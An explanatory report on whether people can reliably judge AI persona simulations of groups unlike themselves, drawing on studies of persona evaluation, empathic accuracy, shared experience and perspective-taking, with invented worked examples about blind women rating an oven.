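# Can people reliably judge whether an AI accurately portrays someone unlike themselves?

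## What is being judged when someone rates a simulated person?

A persona simulation is the text that a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) produces when someone tells it to answer, write or act as a given person, or as a member of a given group, called the target group. *Whose Personae?*, a review of 63 papers by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), quotes prompts as short as "Your race is Black" and "I am a woman. I have 2 kids." At the other extreme, researchers give the model one person's past survey answers and interview transcripts and ask for a "digital twin" of that person.

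Suppose a designer at an oven manufacturer tells an AI model that it is a 58-year-old woman who lost her sight in her forties and lives alone, then asks what she thinks of a new oven with a touchscreen and no knobs. The model answers in character that she would feel nervous, that she has to rely on her other senses, and that she would probably ask her daughter to set the timer. Six sighted colleagues then rate the answer's realism from 1 to 5 at the designer's request, and their average is 4.5. It is unclear what the designer has learned from that score about how blind women would respond to the oven.

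People use such simulations for many purposes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys and behavioural experiments in which simulated participants stand in for recruited ones. Simulated participants appeal to researchers because they cost little, don't tire of long questionnaires, and offer access to elites, small minorities and other groups that are hard to recruit. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 articles on personas for design work, with uses in product development, marketing, education and healthcare. Its examples include chatbots that speak as children with disabilities and personas of people with Down syndrome. Trainee clinicians practise interviews on simulated patients, and social researchers fill artificial towns and social networks with simulated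 residents. Simulation is most tempting when the real people are hard to reach, which is also when the person checking the output is least likely to be one of them.

### One person, an average, a spread

A portrayal is accurate if it agrees with a criterion, meaning independent evidence about real people used to score it. The right criterion depends on what the portrayal should be accurate about, which might be one named individual, the average view in a group, or the spread of views within the group. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) shows that a portrayal can easily match one of these and miss another, and a small invented table makes the same point. In the table, four blind women rate how likely they are to buy the oven, from 1 to 5, and two simulations are meant to reproduce their answers.

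| | Ana | Beth | Carla | Dora | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Simulation A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| Simulation B | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 5 |

Simulation A gets the average exactly right but removes all disagreement among the four women. Simulation B gets both the average and the spread right, but it is wrong about every woman because it matches the real answers to the wrong people. Although simulation A contains no information about any individual, it misses each woman's answer by 1.5 points on average, compared with 3 for simulation B, so it scores better on individual error.

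This happens with real data too. Ahn and colleagues compared language models' predictions of individual people's answers with a baseline that predicts the average human answer for everybody. The baseline did better in all four datasets. After the average answer to each question was subtracted, the squared correlation between the models' predictions and people's departures from that average was between 1.8% and 10.8%. A model can even improve on one object while getting worse on another. In one dataset, further training on human answers raised the spread of a model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but more than halved the share of people's question-by-question individuality that the model captured.

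A simulation of a named individual should be judged against that person's own answers, preferably collected twice, because people do not repeat themselves exactly. Using a dataset in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average was stable. The rest was noise that no simulation could have predicted. Judging a simulation of a group's average requires a sound sample of the group. If one blind woman reads the oven reply and objects that she is nothing like that, she shows that it misrepresents her but gives the designer little information about the average. Judging the spread requires the full distribution of answers from such a sample, and many simulated members to compare with it, so a rater who sees one text at a time cannot judge it.

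Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, scored simulations in several of these ways. They built personas of members of a Dutch household panel from background facts and earlier survey answers, then compared the personas' answers with the same people's later answers. On the panel's core questionnaires, the distance between simulated and real answer distributions (zero means identical) was 0.53 without any personal information and 0.30 with the best persona set-up. Exact matches with the individual's own answer rose much less, from 48% to about 54%. The researchers also sorted real and simulated respondents into types, and in nearly every set-up the two sets of types bore almost no relation to each other. *MetaPersona* (2026) likewise reports individual accuracy, distributions and the relationships between variables separately,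 so readers can see when a simulation does well on one measure but fails on another.

### What raters are asked

Rating studies mostly measure how the text strikes the reader, rather than whether it portrays the person accurately. The Persona Perception Scale, a questionnaire that recurs in design research, covers qualities such as credibility, completeness, consistency, clarity and willingness to use the persona. In other studies, raters judge whether a reply is believable or realistic, whether a human or a machine wrote it, or whether it relies on stereotypes. In this report, a plausibility rating is any score for how believable, realistic or authentic a portrayal seems.

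"Consistent" usually means consistent with the assigned profile. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), annotators saw a profile, a dialogue and a candidate reply, and scored how well the reply fitted the profile on a five-point rubric. *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defined believability partly as consistency with a profile and tested it on 65 characters from series such as *The Simpsons* and *Breaking Bad*. One model playing Homer Simpson said he was Christian, which his profile didn't mention, and the researchers counted this as a hallucination. Checking replies against a profile is sensible for fiction, but a survey simulation consists almost entirely of filling gaps in the profile. The designer's profile of the blind woman is one sentence long and contains none of what the designer wants to know.

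A simulation can also fit its profile too closely. Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVAL4SIM* that a model can make its persona very easy to identify by repeating phrases like "As a teacher, I...", which real teachers seldom use in casual talk. They therefore use conversations between humans as the reference and score a simulation lower if it reveals its persona either less or more than human speakers reveal theirs.

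A plausibility rating is a problematic measure of accuracy because it need not involve anyone from the target group. The rater compares the text with their own idea of that group, so the score will tend to follow accuracy only if that idea is accurate. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) also warns that fluent, assertive wording can lead evaluators to overestimate quality. Larooij and Törnberg (2026), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, report that when studies go on to compare simulated text with real text, the two are often much less alike than the believability scores suggested. The models' replies are longer, more polite and more articulate. They still allow that such ratings can serve as a first plausibility check, which seems fair, since a reply that everyone finds absurd probably deserves a second look.

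Even a well-informed rater can't detect some errors. Amin and colleagues describe a study that compared simulated technology professionals with LinkedIn data. Elite universities accounted for 72% of the simulated profiles and under 9% of the real ones. Each simulated profile could be believable on its own, since some engineers did go to elite universities. The error was in the proportion, and only the comparison with outside data revealed it.

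### When all the raters agree

Raters who share a false belief can agree with one another and still be wrong. Researchers often report agreement among their raters, and readers tend to take it as a sign that the ratings are right. Suppose ten sighted raters all believe that blind people who live alone hardly cook. They all give a 5 to a persona who heats ready meals in the microwave and has no use for an oven, and a 2 to one who bakes every Sunday and complains that she cannot put tactile stickers on a touchscreen. If a proper survey found that most blind people living alone cook every day, the raters would have put the two personas in the wrong order despite agreeing perfectly.

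A little algebra shows why a bigger panel would not have helped. Let $a$ be the score a portrayal deserves, $b$ the error that all raters share, and $e_i$ the private error of rater $i$. The average of $n$ raters is then

$$\bar{r} = a + b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}.$$

If the private errors are independent and unbiased, the last term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, but the shared error $b$ does not. Disagreement over the portrayal comes only from the $e$ terms, so close agreement is evidence that private errors are small, but it is not evidence about the size of $b$.

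The same problem arises when researchers validate an AI judge by its agreement with people. *GAUGE* (2026) studies simulated customers who talk to automated service agents, where a separate check can establish whether the agent did the task. An AI judge's scores may closely match human satisfaction and still rank the agents badly, because satisfaction does not always match success. In the oven example, no such check exists until somebody asks blind people.

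### Insiders, outsiders and three ways to go wrong

An insider is a rater who belongs to the target group, and an outsider is one who doesn't. A blind woman who reads the oven reply knows her own experience of blindness firsthand, plus whatever she has picked up about other blind people's. Outsiders vary widely, and a mobility instructor who has worked with blind clients for twenty years (an immersed outsider) is in a different position from the designer's colleagues.

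A misportrayal is a portrayal closer to what outsiders say about a group than to what its members say. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) quotes a model that, when answering as a visually impaired person about immigration, began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances".

Flattening means that simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. Wang and colleagues trace it to training that rewards a model for more likely text, which favours the typical answer over the range of answers people give.

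A caricature makes a group easy to recognise by exaggerating what sets it apart. Amin and colleagues discuss, for example, design personas of people with physical disabilities whose main feature is a wheelchair.

### How studies check their personas

Many articles on simulated personas do not evaluate them, or do not explain how they did. Of the 81 articles in the review by Amin and colleagues, 37 give no clear account of any evaluation. The review's abstract describes these articles, 45% of the total, a little more bluntly as ones that "lack evaluation". Of the other 44, most (25) relied on human evaluators, ten on computed measures such as vocabulary diversity, and nine on a comparison with reference data, established standards or existing frameworks. Twelve used a language model somewhere in the evaluation, and in some cases the same model had written the personas. Only 25 of the 81 took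 feedback from the people who would use the personas or from the people portrayed, so at most 25 consulted the people portrayed.

Those figures concern personas for design, but simulations of social behaviour have a similar problem. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which simulated people interact. Subjective assessment was the primary method in 22 of them and the only method in 15. This category includes raters' impressions and looser claims that the results resemble known social patterns. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers take raters' failure to tell model text from human text as evidence that a simulation is valid. Larooij and Törnberg observe in an earlier version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), that such a test is easy to pass if raters see a single text with no human text beside it.

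Studies that simulate survey answers make more comparisons with human data, but many compare only averages. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues examined, 35 checked only averages, 11 checked distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. None of the six reported whether its simulation was more accurate than predicting the average answer for everyone.

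A study has to settle whom it portrays before it can choose a criterion for judging the portrayal. Batzner and colleagues found that 43% of the 63 papers they reviewed aimed at a "general population", and that only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of design choices in social simulation, adds that the field has not agreed on a set of measures for "realistic".

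### What a rating depends on

When raters have no criterion at hand, they have to supply one from memory. The value of their rating then depends on whether they have a correct picture of the group, apply it to the text, and notice what is missing. Applying it is harder when the text is fluent and the form requires a number from 1 to 5. Noticing what is missing is a separate difficulty. The designer's colleagues may know, if asked, that many appliances can speak, but still not notice that the simulated woman never asks whether this one does.

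An omission gives a rater nothing on the page to react to. *S$^2$-MAS* (2026) suggests that judges can differ widely in how well they catch omissions, although the judges in its error test were AI systems. Six human raters had given 100 personas, built from survey records, an average of 4.57 out of 5. The researchers then planted known errors in personas and counted how often a judge lowered the relevant score by at least one point. When the error was a missing piece of information, one AI judge caught all 24 cases and the other caught two.

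## How accurately can people infer what another person thinks and feels?

A rater who judges a simulated person from memory has to guess how a real person of that kind would think and feel. Psychologists have measured how well people make such guesses about real individuals by comparing the guesses with what those individuals reported thinking and feeling. They call this skill empathic accuracy, though it has little to do with kindness.

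### How a guess gets its score

William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, developed the usual method with colleagues around 1990. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's Minds...*, describe how it works:

1. The researchers film a speaker in a conversation or an interview.
2. The speaker watches the recording, stops it at each point where they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes that down. In some studies the recording stops at fixed intervals instead.
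3. Another person, the perceiver, watches the same recording. It stops at the same points, and the perceiver writes down a best guess at what the speaker was thinking or feeling.
4. Independent coders compare each guess with the speaker's report and award points for the match.

The perceiver can be the speaker's partner in the filmed conversation or a stranger who sees the film later.

In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words*, Hodges and Kezer (2021) had at least three coders score each guess from 0 (different content) to 3 (the guess captures the gist, with nothing missing or wrong), then divided the average by 3 to get a score between 0 and 1. The speakers were nine men who had grown up in the Middle East and were studying in the United States. The reported thoughts in the table come from two of these men, but the guesses and points are invented.

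| Reported thought | Perceiver's guess | Three coders' points | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word in English | He is trying to remember an English word | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| A recent idea of his, "don't follow yourself" | He finds it awkward to describe himself | 0, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The perceiver's overall score is the average of the two, 0.56. The first thought was easy to infer because the man had just said aloud that he was trying to think of the word. The second man had said only that he didn't like to describe himself, which gave no hint of what he was thinking.

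The 326 White American students in the study averaged 0.09, far below the invented perceiver's score. This average isn't the share of guesses they got right, because a perceiver could score 0.09 either by being exactly right once in eleven attempts or by earning an occasional point.

A second method measures how positive or negative the speaker felt, not what they were thinking. The speaker moves a slider to rate their feelings from moment to moment, the perceiver uses a slider to estimate those feelings, and the score depends on how closely the two sets of ratings agree. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that scored people by both methods, and the two scores were uncorrelated. A result from one method therefore may not hold for the other.

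### Strangers, friends and spouses

In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes gave typical scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Strangers who have just talked to each other average about 20, close friends about 30, and married couples the same or slightly more. Someone who relies only on the general theme of the conversation and on stereotypes about the speaker gets about 5. Scores seem to peak at around 60, and Ickes had never seen anyone reach the high 70s. These figures are rough, and scores depend heavily on how openly the speaker talks, so small differences between studies mean little.

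Cultural distance may explain the students' score of 9 out of 100, but the study had no Middle Eastern perceivers to compare them with, and these particular men may have been hard for anyone to read. The students also only watched the men on film, whereas Ickes's strangers had talked to each other.

Friends infer each other's thoughts and feelings more accurately than strangers do, mainly because they know more about each other. In Ickes's research, pairs of male friends talked more and had more similar personalities than pairs of male strangers, but neither difference explained their higher accuracy. Their knowledge of each other's lives did, because it let them follow thoughts about events outside the conversation. A blind person rating a blind persona shares a characteristic with her but has never met her, and so lacks this kind of knowledge.

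Even married couples tend to overestimate how well they know each other. Nicholas Epley, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, asked married people to rate 20 statements, such as "I'd rather stay in than go out partying", on a seven-point scale, and asked their spouses to predict the ratings. The spouses got 4.9 right on average, compared with 2.8 for random guessing, The World (2015) reports. The test was strict, since a guess that was one point off counted as a miss. But Epley told the University of Chicago Magazine that couples believe they do much better than chance when they do only slightly better. A rater's confidence that they understand another person is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

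Hodges and colleagues doubt that finding unusually perceptive raters would solve the problem, because researchers have found few traits that reliably go with high scores in Ickes's method. In *Reading Between the Minds*, Lewis and colleagues (2012) had 161 people infer the thoughts of new mothers and found that accuracy varied most between different thoughts from the same mother. In Hodges and Kezer's data, differences between perceivers explained about 11% of the variation in accuracy. The difficulty of the thought seems to matter at least as much as who is guessing it.

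### Does it help to have lived through the same thing?

If shared experience improves accuracy, researchers should recruit raters who have lived the life a persona describes. In 2010, Sara Hodges and colleagues ran a fairly clean test of whether it does, using new motherhood. They filmed 20 new mothers and showed the films to three groups of 20 women: those who had never been mothers, those pregnant with their first child, and those who had just had their first child. Viewers whose experience was closer to the speaker's felt more concern for her. When the speakers later saw the viewers' responses, they felt better understood by these women, who were nevertheless no more accurate about what the speakers had been thinking.

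The speakers' impression of being understood thus had little to do with whether the perceiver had read them correctly. The lack of a difference in accuracy between the groups is less certain. A study comparing two groups of 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, so this study could easily have missed a modest advantage for the new mothers.

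In four studies reported in *Different faces of empathy* (Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer, 2020), 803 people watched films of young women talking about something painful in their own lives, such as a parent's illness or signs that a partner was cheating. The viewers rated how strongly the speaker felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. In all four studies, viewers with similar experience were less accurate, although the researchers had expected them to be more accurate. Across the studies, someone one standard deviation above average in similar experience was about 0.37 standard deviations below average in accuracy.

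Most people expect the reverse. In the last two studies, 77% and 81% of participants said that people who had been through something similar would understand another person's feelings better. Anyone who recruits raters by intuition will probably choose such people too.

These studies measured similar experience by asking people about it, so they can't show that the experience caused the lower accuracy. The first study's wording was also loose enough that a perceiver could claim familiarity with an event because it had happened to someone they knew. Careless answering could also explain some of the pattern. Most people in the first study reported little familiarity, so a participant who clicked at random would have looked both more experienced than average and less accurate. That explanation fits the last two studies less well, because average familiarity there was close to the middle of the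 scale and the relation persisted even though the researchers had removed inattentive participants.

In *Experience similarity, mindful awareness, and accurate interpersonal understanding* (2022), Yoona Kang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania showed 77 women aged 18 to 25 a film of a young woman telling an emotional story from her past. The participants then used a slider to track her feelings. They also retold the story in the first person, and coders checked each retelling against a list of 66 facts. The 31 women who reported a similar experience tracked the speaker's feelings less closely than the 41 who reported none, and they recalled about three fewer facts. The poorer recall is striking because all the facts were in the film, and recalling them required no insight into anyone's mind.

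Both differences were only moderately clear statistically, and both come from a single speaker. Only one participant said she'd had the same experience as the speaker, while the rest of the "similar" group chose "I had a kind of similar experience". A rough resemblance may do the most harm, since it invites a comparison that doesn't quite fit, but one participant with the same experience is too few to test this.

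None of this research found that similar experience improved accuracy. The evidence that it reduces accuracy is weaker, and comes only from studies that scored ratings of feelings, not the content of thoughts. All of these speakers explained their situation on film, so an insider's background knowledge could add little. But a persona's text often describes the situation incompletely or incorrectly. A blind reader may know at once that tactile stickers are useless on a touchscreen whose layout changes, and none of these experiments tested that kind of knowledge.

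### How shared experience misleads

People often misread others through projection, assuming that another person reacts as they would. A common explanation, which Israelashvili and colleagues take from earlier work by Epley and others, is that people start from their own reaction and adjust it for what they know about the other person, but usually not enough. Someone who has been through the same event starts from a particularly vivid reaction.

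The four invented blind women who rated the oven show when this helps. Ana gave it 1 out of 5, Beth 2, Carla 4 and Dora 5. Suppose Dora has to guess Ana's rating after hearing her talk about her kitchen, and that what Ana says would lead an attentive listener to guess 2. If Dora gives equal weight to her own reaction and to Ana's words, her guess is

$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3.5,$$

which is 2.5 points too high. A sighted listener with no feelings about the oven goes by Ana's words alone, guesses 2, and is off by only 1. Now suppose that Carla talks in the same gloomy way, so that her words also suggest a 2 although her real rating is 4. Dora again guesses 3.5 and this time misses by half a point, while the sighted listener misses by 2. Projection helps when two people are alike in the relevant respect and misleads when they differ, and belonging to the same group does not guarantee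 that they are alike.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In the 2010 study of mothers, the new mothers projected their own experiences onto the speakers. In one of Israelashvili and colleagues' studies, the researchers had some participants first rate how they themselves would feel in the speaker's situation and others first rate the speaker's feelings. Those who rated themselves first were less accurate, with a total error across the ten emotions of 19.8 points, compared with 18.5 for the others. The effect was small, but because the researchers controlled the order, it is better evidence of cause than the link with past experience.

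Distress also seems to play a part. In the last of the four studies, perceivers who had been through something similar felt more upset by the film, and their distress accounted for a little over half of the link between experience and lower accuracy. They also felt more concern for the speaker, which went with slightly higher accuracy. Distress may matter less for a rater reading about an oven than for one reading a persona of an abuse survivor. Projection can happen without distress, and Kang suggests it as one possible reason for the Pennsylvania result. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Do Shared Life Experiences Make It Harder to Understand Others?*, Kang describes shared experience as a possible "biased lens" but says the data do not test this directly.

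People can also misremember their own experiences as time passes. Kang and colleagues cite Ruttan and colleagues (2015), who found that people who have come through a hardship can judge those still in it more harshly, because they underestimate how bad it was. A rater who has been blind for thirty years may similarly misremember what the first year of blindness was like.

Projection is less of a problem when the question is about a group. Suppose each of the four women has to guess the average rating among blind women and simply gives her own. Every guess is wrong, but the guesses average 3, the correct answer. Projection errors differ from one insider to the next, so they can cancel out across a fair sample of insiders, while an error that all raters share cannot. They would not cancel out in a panel made up entirely of women who share Dora's rating.

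### Where insiders have done better

*On the Universality and Cultural Specificity of Emotion Recognition* (2002), by the psychologists Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady, pooled earlier studies in which people identified emotions from faces, voices and other nonverbal cues. People did better than chance with every cultural group, but they did better still with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. This advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. Members of majorities were also worse at recognising minorities' emotions than minorities were at recognising theirs, which raises doubts about using panels of majority raters to assess minority personas.

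David Matsumoto, another emotion researcher, objected in the same year that many of the pooled studies could not test for such an advantage. He argued that a fair test would have both groups judge equivalent expressions from both groups. Otherwise, a group might seem hard to read because its photographs were poor. Elfenbein and Ambady replied that making the expressions equivalent would remove the small cultural differences in how people show an emotion, which they thought caused the advantage. In their view, these differences are like dialects of a language, and people read their own group better because they know its dialect.

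Later work suggested that part of the insider advantage may also come from people being motivated to pay more attention to members of their own group. In 2010, Steven Young and Kurt Hugenberg sorted people into groups using a sham personality test and showed them faces labelled as belonging to their own group or the other one. Participants recognised emotions better in faces with their own group's label, although the groups were fictitious and so had no dialect to know.

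It is hard to say how much of this applies to written personas, because a reader gets no face or voice. Hodges and colleagues note that in the few studies that measured both, skill at inferring thoughts was unrelated to scores on common tests of reading nonverbal cues. Written language also has dialects, and an insider may notice wording that no member of the group would use, but emotion-recognition studies do not test that.

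Ickes told Bye about experiments at Ghent University in which people diagnosed with Asperger's syndrome (now part of the autism spectrum) were somewhat less accurate than others at inferring the thoughts of filmed strangers. The gap narrowed when the filmed conversations were more structured. Researchers long treated such results as signs of a deficit in autistic people. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other, and called this the "double empathy problem".

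Some evidence supports the half of Milton's claim that earlier research had neglected, that non-autistic people misread autistic people. Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues (2016) filmed autistic and non-autistic people as they reacted to events such as hearing a joke, then asked non-autistic viewers to work out what had happened. The viewers did worse when the filmed person was autistic. The evidence that autistic people understand one another especially well is weaker. Catherine Crompton and colleagues reported in 2020 that a story passed along a chain of autistic people kept about as much detail as one passed among non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. When Crompton and colleagues repeated the test with a much larger sample in 2025, they found no such difference. Together, these studies give a reason to distrust non-autistic people's ratings of autistic personas, but they do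 not establish that autistic raters would be accurate.

### What pay and feedback change

Paying people for accuracy can make them better at inferring what others think and feel. Klein and Hodges, in *Gender Differences and Motivation in Empathic Accuracy* (2001), ran three studies with American college students. In one, women were more accurate than men only if they had first answered questions about their sympathy for the speaker, which may have reminded them that others expect women to be empathic. When the researchers paid for accuracy, both sexes improved and the difference disappeared. Some of what looks like inability is therefore a lack of effort, and raters who judge many AI personas at a flat rate have little reason to make an effort.

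Hodges and colleagues describe the wider evidence on motivation as mixed, with some studies finding that it lowers accuracy. The effect depends partly on what people are motivated to do. They cite work by Simpson and colleagues in which people became worse at reading their partner's thoughts when they felt threatened by a discussion of how attractive the partner found others. Hostility can also lower accuracy. Ickes described research in which husbands watched films of women talking about their marriages. When a woman became distraught, abusive husbands reported feeling contempt and read her less accurately than other husbands did. They tended to assume in advance that women are always thinking critical and rejecting things about men.

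Feedback is one of the few kinds of training that seem to help. According to Ickes, people who learned during a single session what a speaker had been thinking improved by about 10% at inferring that speaker's thoughts. But feedback requires correct answers to compare the judgments with. Someone who rates AI personas of blind people can't learn from their mistakes until a researcher has asked blind people the same questions, and by then the designer needs the rater less.

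### A persona has no thoughts to check

All of these studies concern real individuals, usually on film, whereas a persona's rater has only text. Losing the picture matters less than one might expect. Hodges and Kezer describe two earlier experiments in which perceivers who only heard a speaker did about as well as those who also saw the speaker. In one of the two, perceivers with nothing but a written transcript did worse than those who could hear the speaker, but better than those who had only the pictures. Words carry most of the useful information, and perceivers whose guesses stayed close to the speaker's words were more accurate in Hodges and Kezer's own study too. (So were those whose guesses matched common stereotypes of the group.)

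That reliance on words is a problem when the speaker is a persona. A real speaker's words are evidence of a state of mind that the speaker can also report separately, and researchers score a rater's inference by comparing it with that report. The simulated blind woman who writes that a touchscreen would make her nervous has no state of mind to report. A rater who concludes that she is nervous has understood the text correctly but has learned nothing about whether blind women would be nervous. Asking the model what its character was thinking would only produce more text from the same source.

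Rating a persona is also a different task from the one Ickes studied. In his method, the perceiver hears a real person and infers what that person was thinking. Someone rating a persona starts from a description, such as "58, lost her sight in her forties, lives alone", and judges whether a person who fits it would say what is on the page. This requires knowing what people in the group tend to say and how much they differ, so even someone who scored perfectly on Ickes's test might do it poorly. The scores for strangers and spouses are therefore not estimates of how accurately people rate personas. But strangers who have just talked to each other score about 20 out of 100, which makes it hard to assume that people already have an accurate model of other minds.

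## Does imagining another person's point of view make a judge more accurate?

To improve their guesses, the designer could ask the six sighted colleagues to imagine being a blind woman who lives alone before they score the oven reply. Psychologists call this perspective-taking. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which participants told to put themselves in another person's shoes were, on average, slightly less accurate than participants given no such instruction. Of 336 people asked to predict the results, about 68% expected the perspective-takers to be more accurate, and only 16% expected them to be less accurate.

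### Starting from one's own view

Judges told to imagine another person's point of view may still project their own, because people who start from their own reaction usually adjust it too little. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) explains why. People adjust their reaction in small steps and stop at the first estimate of the other person's view that seems plausible to them. That estimate tends to be too close to their own reaction.

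If the account is right, people in a hurry should stay closer to their own view. To test this, the researchers had 96 students read stories about a man named Tom. In one, Tom has either loved or hated a comedian's show, and he leaves his friend Steve a message about how "hilarious" the comedian is. Steve doesn't know what Tom thought of the show, so the students' knowledge of Tom's opinion should not affect their guess about whether Steve will hear sarcasm. Hurried students expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages when they knew Tom's experience had been bad, and in 28% when they knew it had been good. Among students who took their time, the figures were 50% and 45%.

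Money had a similar effect. In another of the experiments, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without labels. Their average estimate was 65%. When the most accurate student stood to win a $50 gift certificate, the average fell to 54%, close to the 50% who had told the drinks apart in a pretest.

In both experiments, people had the facts they needed to correct themselves because they knew exactly what the other person had not been told, but a sighted rater has no such facts about a blind woman's life. Van Boven and colleagues propose that people also judge others' emotions by starting from how they themselves would react in the same situation. A sighted colleague would presumably start by imagining suddenly going blind in front of a hot oven. But the woman in the designer's prompt is 58 and lost her sight in her forties,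 so she has had at least nine years to learn to cook without it. Eyal and colleagues give a similar example of a poor simulation, in which a sighted person walks around a room blindfolded to learn what lifelong blindness is like.

The colleague may not start from their own view at all. Epley and colleagues suggest that people may anchor on their own view less often when they already have a stereotype of the group they are judging.

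### Twenty-five experiments

In the first 15 experiments by Eyal and colleagues, participants judged strangers in photographs or on film. They named the emotion in a face or a posture, chose the word that best described a pair of eyes, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone was lying. The perspective-takers tried to see things "as if you were that person", while the control group received no special instructions. Among the 1,103 people in these two conditions, the perspective-takers scored 0.26 standard deviations lower than the control group.

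The next nine experiments used people who had at least met, because a photograph of a stranger gives a perspective-taker little information. Romantic partners predicted how much the other liked 37 activities or agreed with a list of opinions. Strangers who had just introduced themselves predicted each other's ratings of films, jokes, videos or art. MBA students acted out a performance review and then guessed what the other party thought. In most of these experiments, the control group could use whatever strategy they thought best. Among the 825 people in the two conditions, the perspective-takers' predictions were off by slightly more than the control group's, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. The two groups got about the same number of predictions exactly right, and the correlation between predictions and answers did not clearly differ.

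Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). On the test with 24 photographs of faces, where the standard deviation was about 2.5, that is a loss of a little over half a correct answer. Few of the individual experiments showed a clear loss, and those losses did not reliably recur when the researchers repeated the test. The evidence that the instruction doesn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

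In the first 15 experiments, perspective-takers reported trying harder to adopt the other person's view and took longer to answer, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Instructions to think especially hard or to copy the other person's smile made no clear difference. People became less accurate when told to follow their intuition or consult their own feelings, though each of these instructions was tested in a single experiment.

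These tasks differ from rating a persona because everyone in the control groups was already trying to work out what another person thought or felt. A colleague who scores the oven reply for realism may respond only to how well the text reads, without thinking about blind women. Telling such a rater to think about real blind women could help. Eyal and colleagues accept that perspective-taking might lead people to use knowledge they would otherwise overlook, but their experiments did not test this.

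### What replaces the rater's own view

Perspective-taking did make people less self-centred on at least one kind of test. In four of the experiments, participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Perspective-takers were less likely than the control group to expect Vicki to look in the red container, where they knew the violin was.

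In the violin problem, the reader's own knowledge is always misleading, so a less self-centred answer is also more accurate. Outside such problems, a person's own view can be a good guide to someone else's. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch in which married people would have predicted their partner's preferences more accurately if they had given their own instead. In seven of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, some participants had to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did. Their answers became much more self-centred, but not clearly less accurate.

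A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a sighted colleague would rate the oven 4 out of 5, but believes that blind people cannot manage touchscreens, which suggests a rating of 1. The colleague has to estimate the average rating among blind women and mixes the two numbers, giving weight $w$ to their own rating:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times 4 + (1 - w) \times 1.$$

Imagining being a blind woman lowers $w$, say from 0.75 to 0.25.

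| | Estimate | Error if the true average is 3 | Error if the true average is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before imagining ($w = 0.75$) | 3.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| After imagining ($w = 0.25$) | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The four invented women who rated the oven gave it an average of 3, so imagining their point of view makes the colleague less self-centred but five times as wrong. If the average had been 1.5, the same shift would have made the colleague more accurate. In both cases the colleague has learned nothing about blind women, because the estimate of 1 comes from a belief the colleague already held.

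*Perspective-taking increases emotionality and empathy but does not reduce harmful biases* (Sherman, Cupo and Mithlo, 2020) reports a study in which 120 students wrote their impressions of early twentieth-century portraits of Native Americans. One group was first told to imagine a day in the life of the person pictured. These students wrote with more empathy and emotion than a control group, but they still used stereotypes, in some cases more often. The researchers also ran the study with museum visitors. The study measured bias rather than accuracy, because nobody could ask the people in the portraits what they had been thinking.

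However, Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000) in which perspective-taking made young people rely less on stereotypes about the elderly. They add that this may not have made the young people more accurate, since some beliefs about age are fairly accurate. Their own experiments do not explain why accuracy fell, so greater reliance on stereotypes remains a plausible guess.

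### When imagining does help

The violin problem suggests that the instruction could help a rater who has the relevant fact but forgets to use it. Suppose the designer's colleagues know that the oven can read its menus aloud, but the prompt told the simulated woman only that it has a touchscreen and no knobs. A colleague who forgets how little she was told may mark her nervousness as unrealistic. Imagining her situation could prevent that mistake. More generally, Epley and Eyal (2019) conclude in *Through a looking glass, darkly* that perspective-taking is likely to raise accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

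Perspective-taking might also help people who already know the other person well. In one experiment by Eyal and colleagues, romantic partners who took the other's perspective predicted 6.0 of 21 opinions exactly, against 4.9 in the control group. In a repeat with other couples, the perspective-takers got 4.0 and the control group 4.6. One of the three experiments on fake smiles also favoured perspective-taking, but with about 30 comparisons in all, one or two chance successes are unsurprising. The pooled result for partners is too imprecise to rule out a small benefit. A specialist who knows blind people's lives well might therefore gain something from being told to take their perspective, though no such specialist took part in these experiments.

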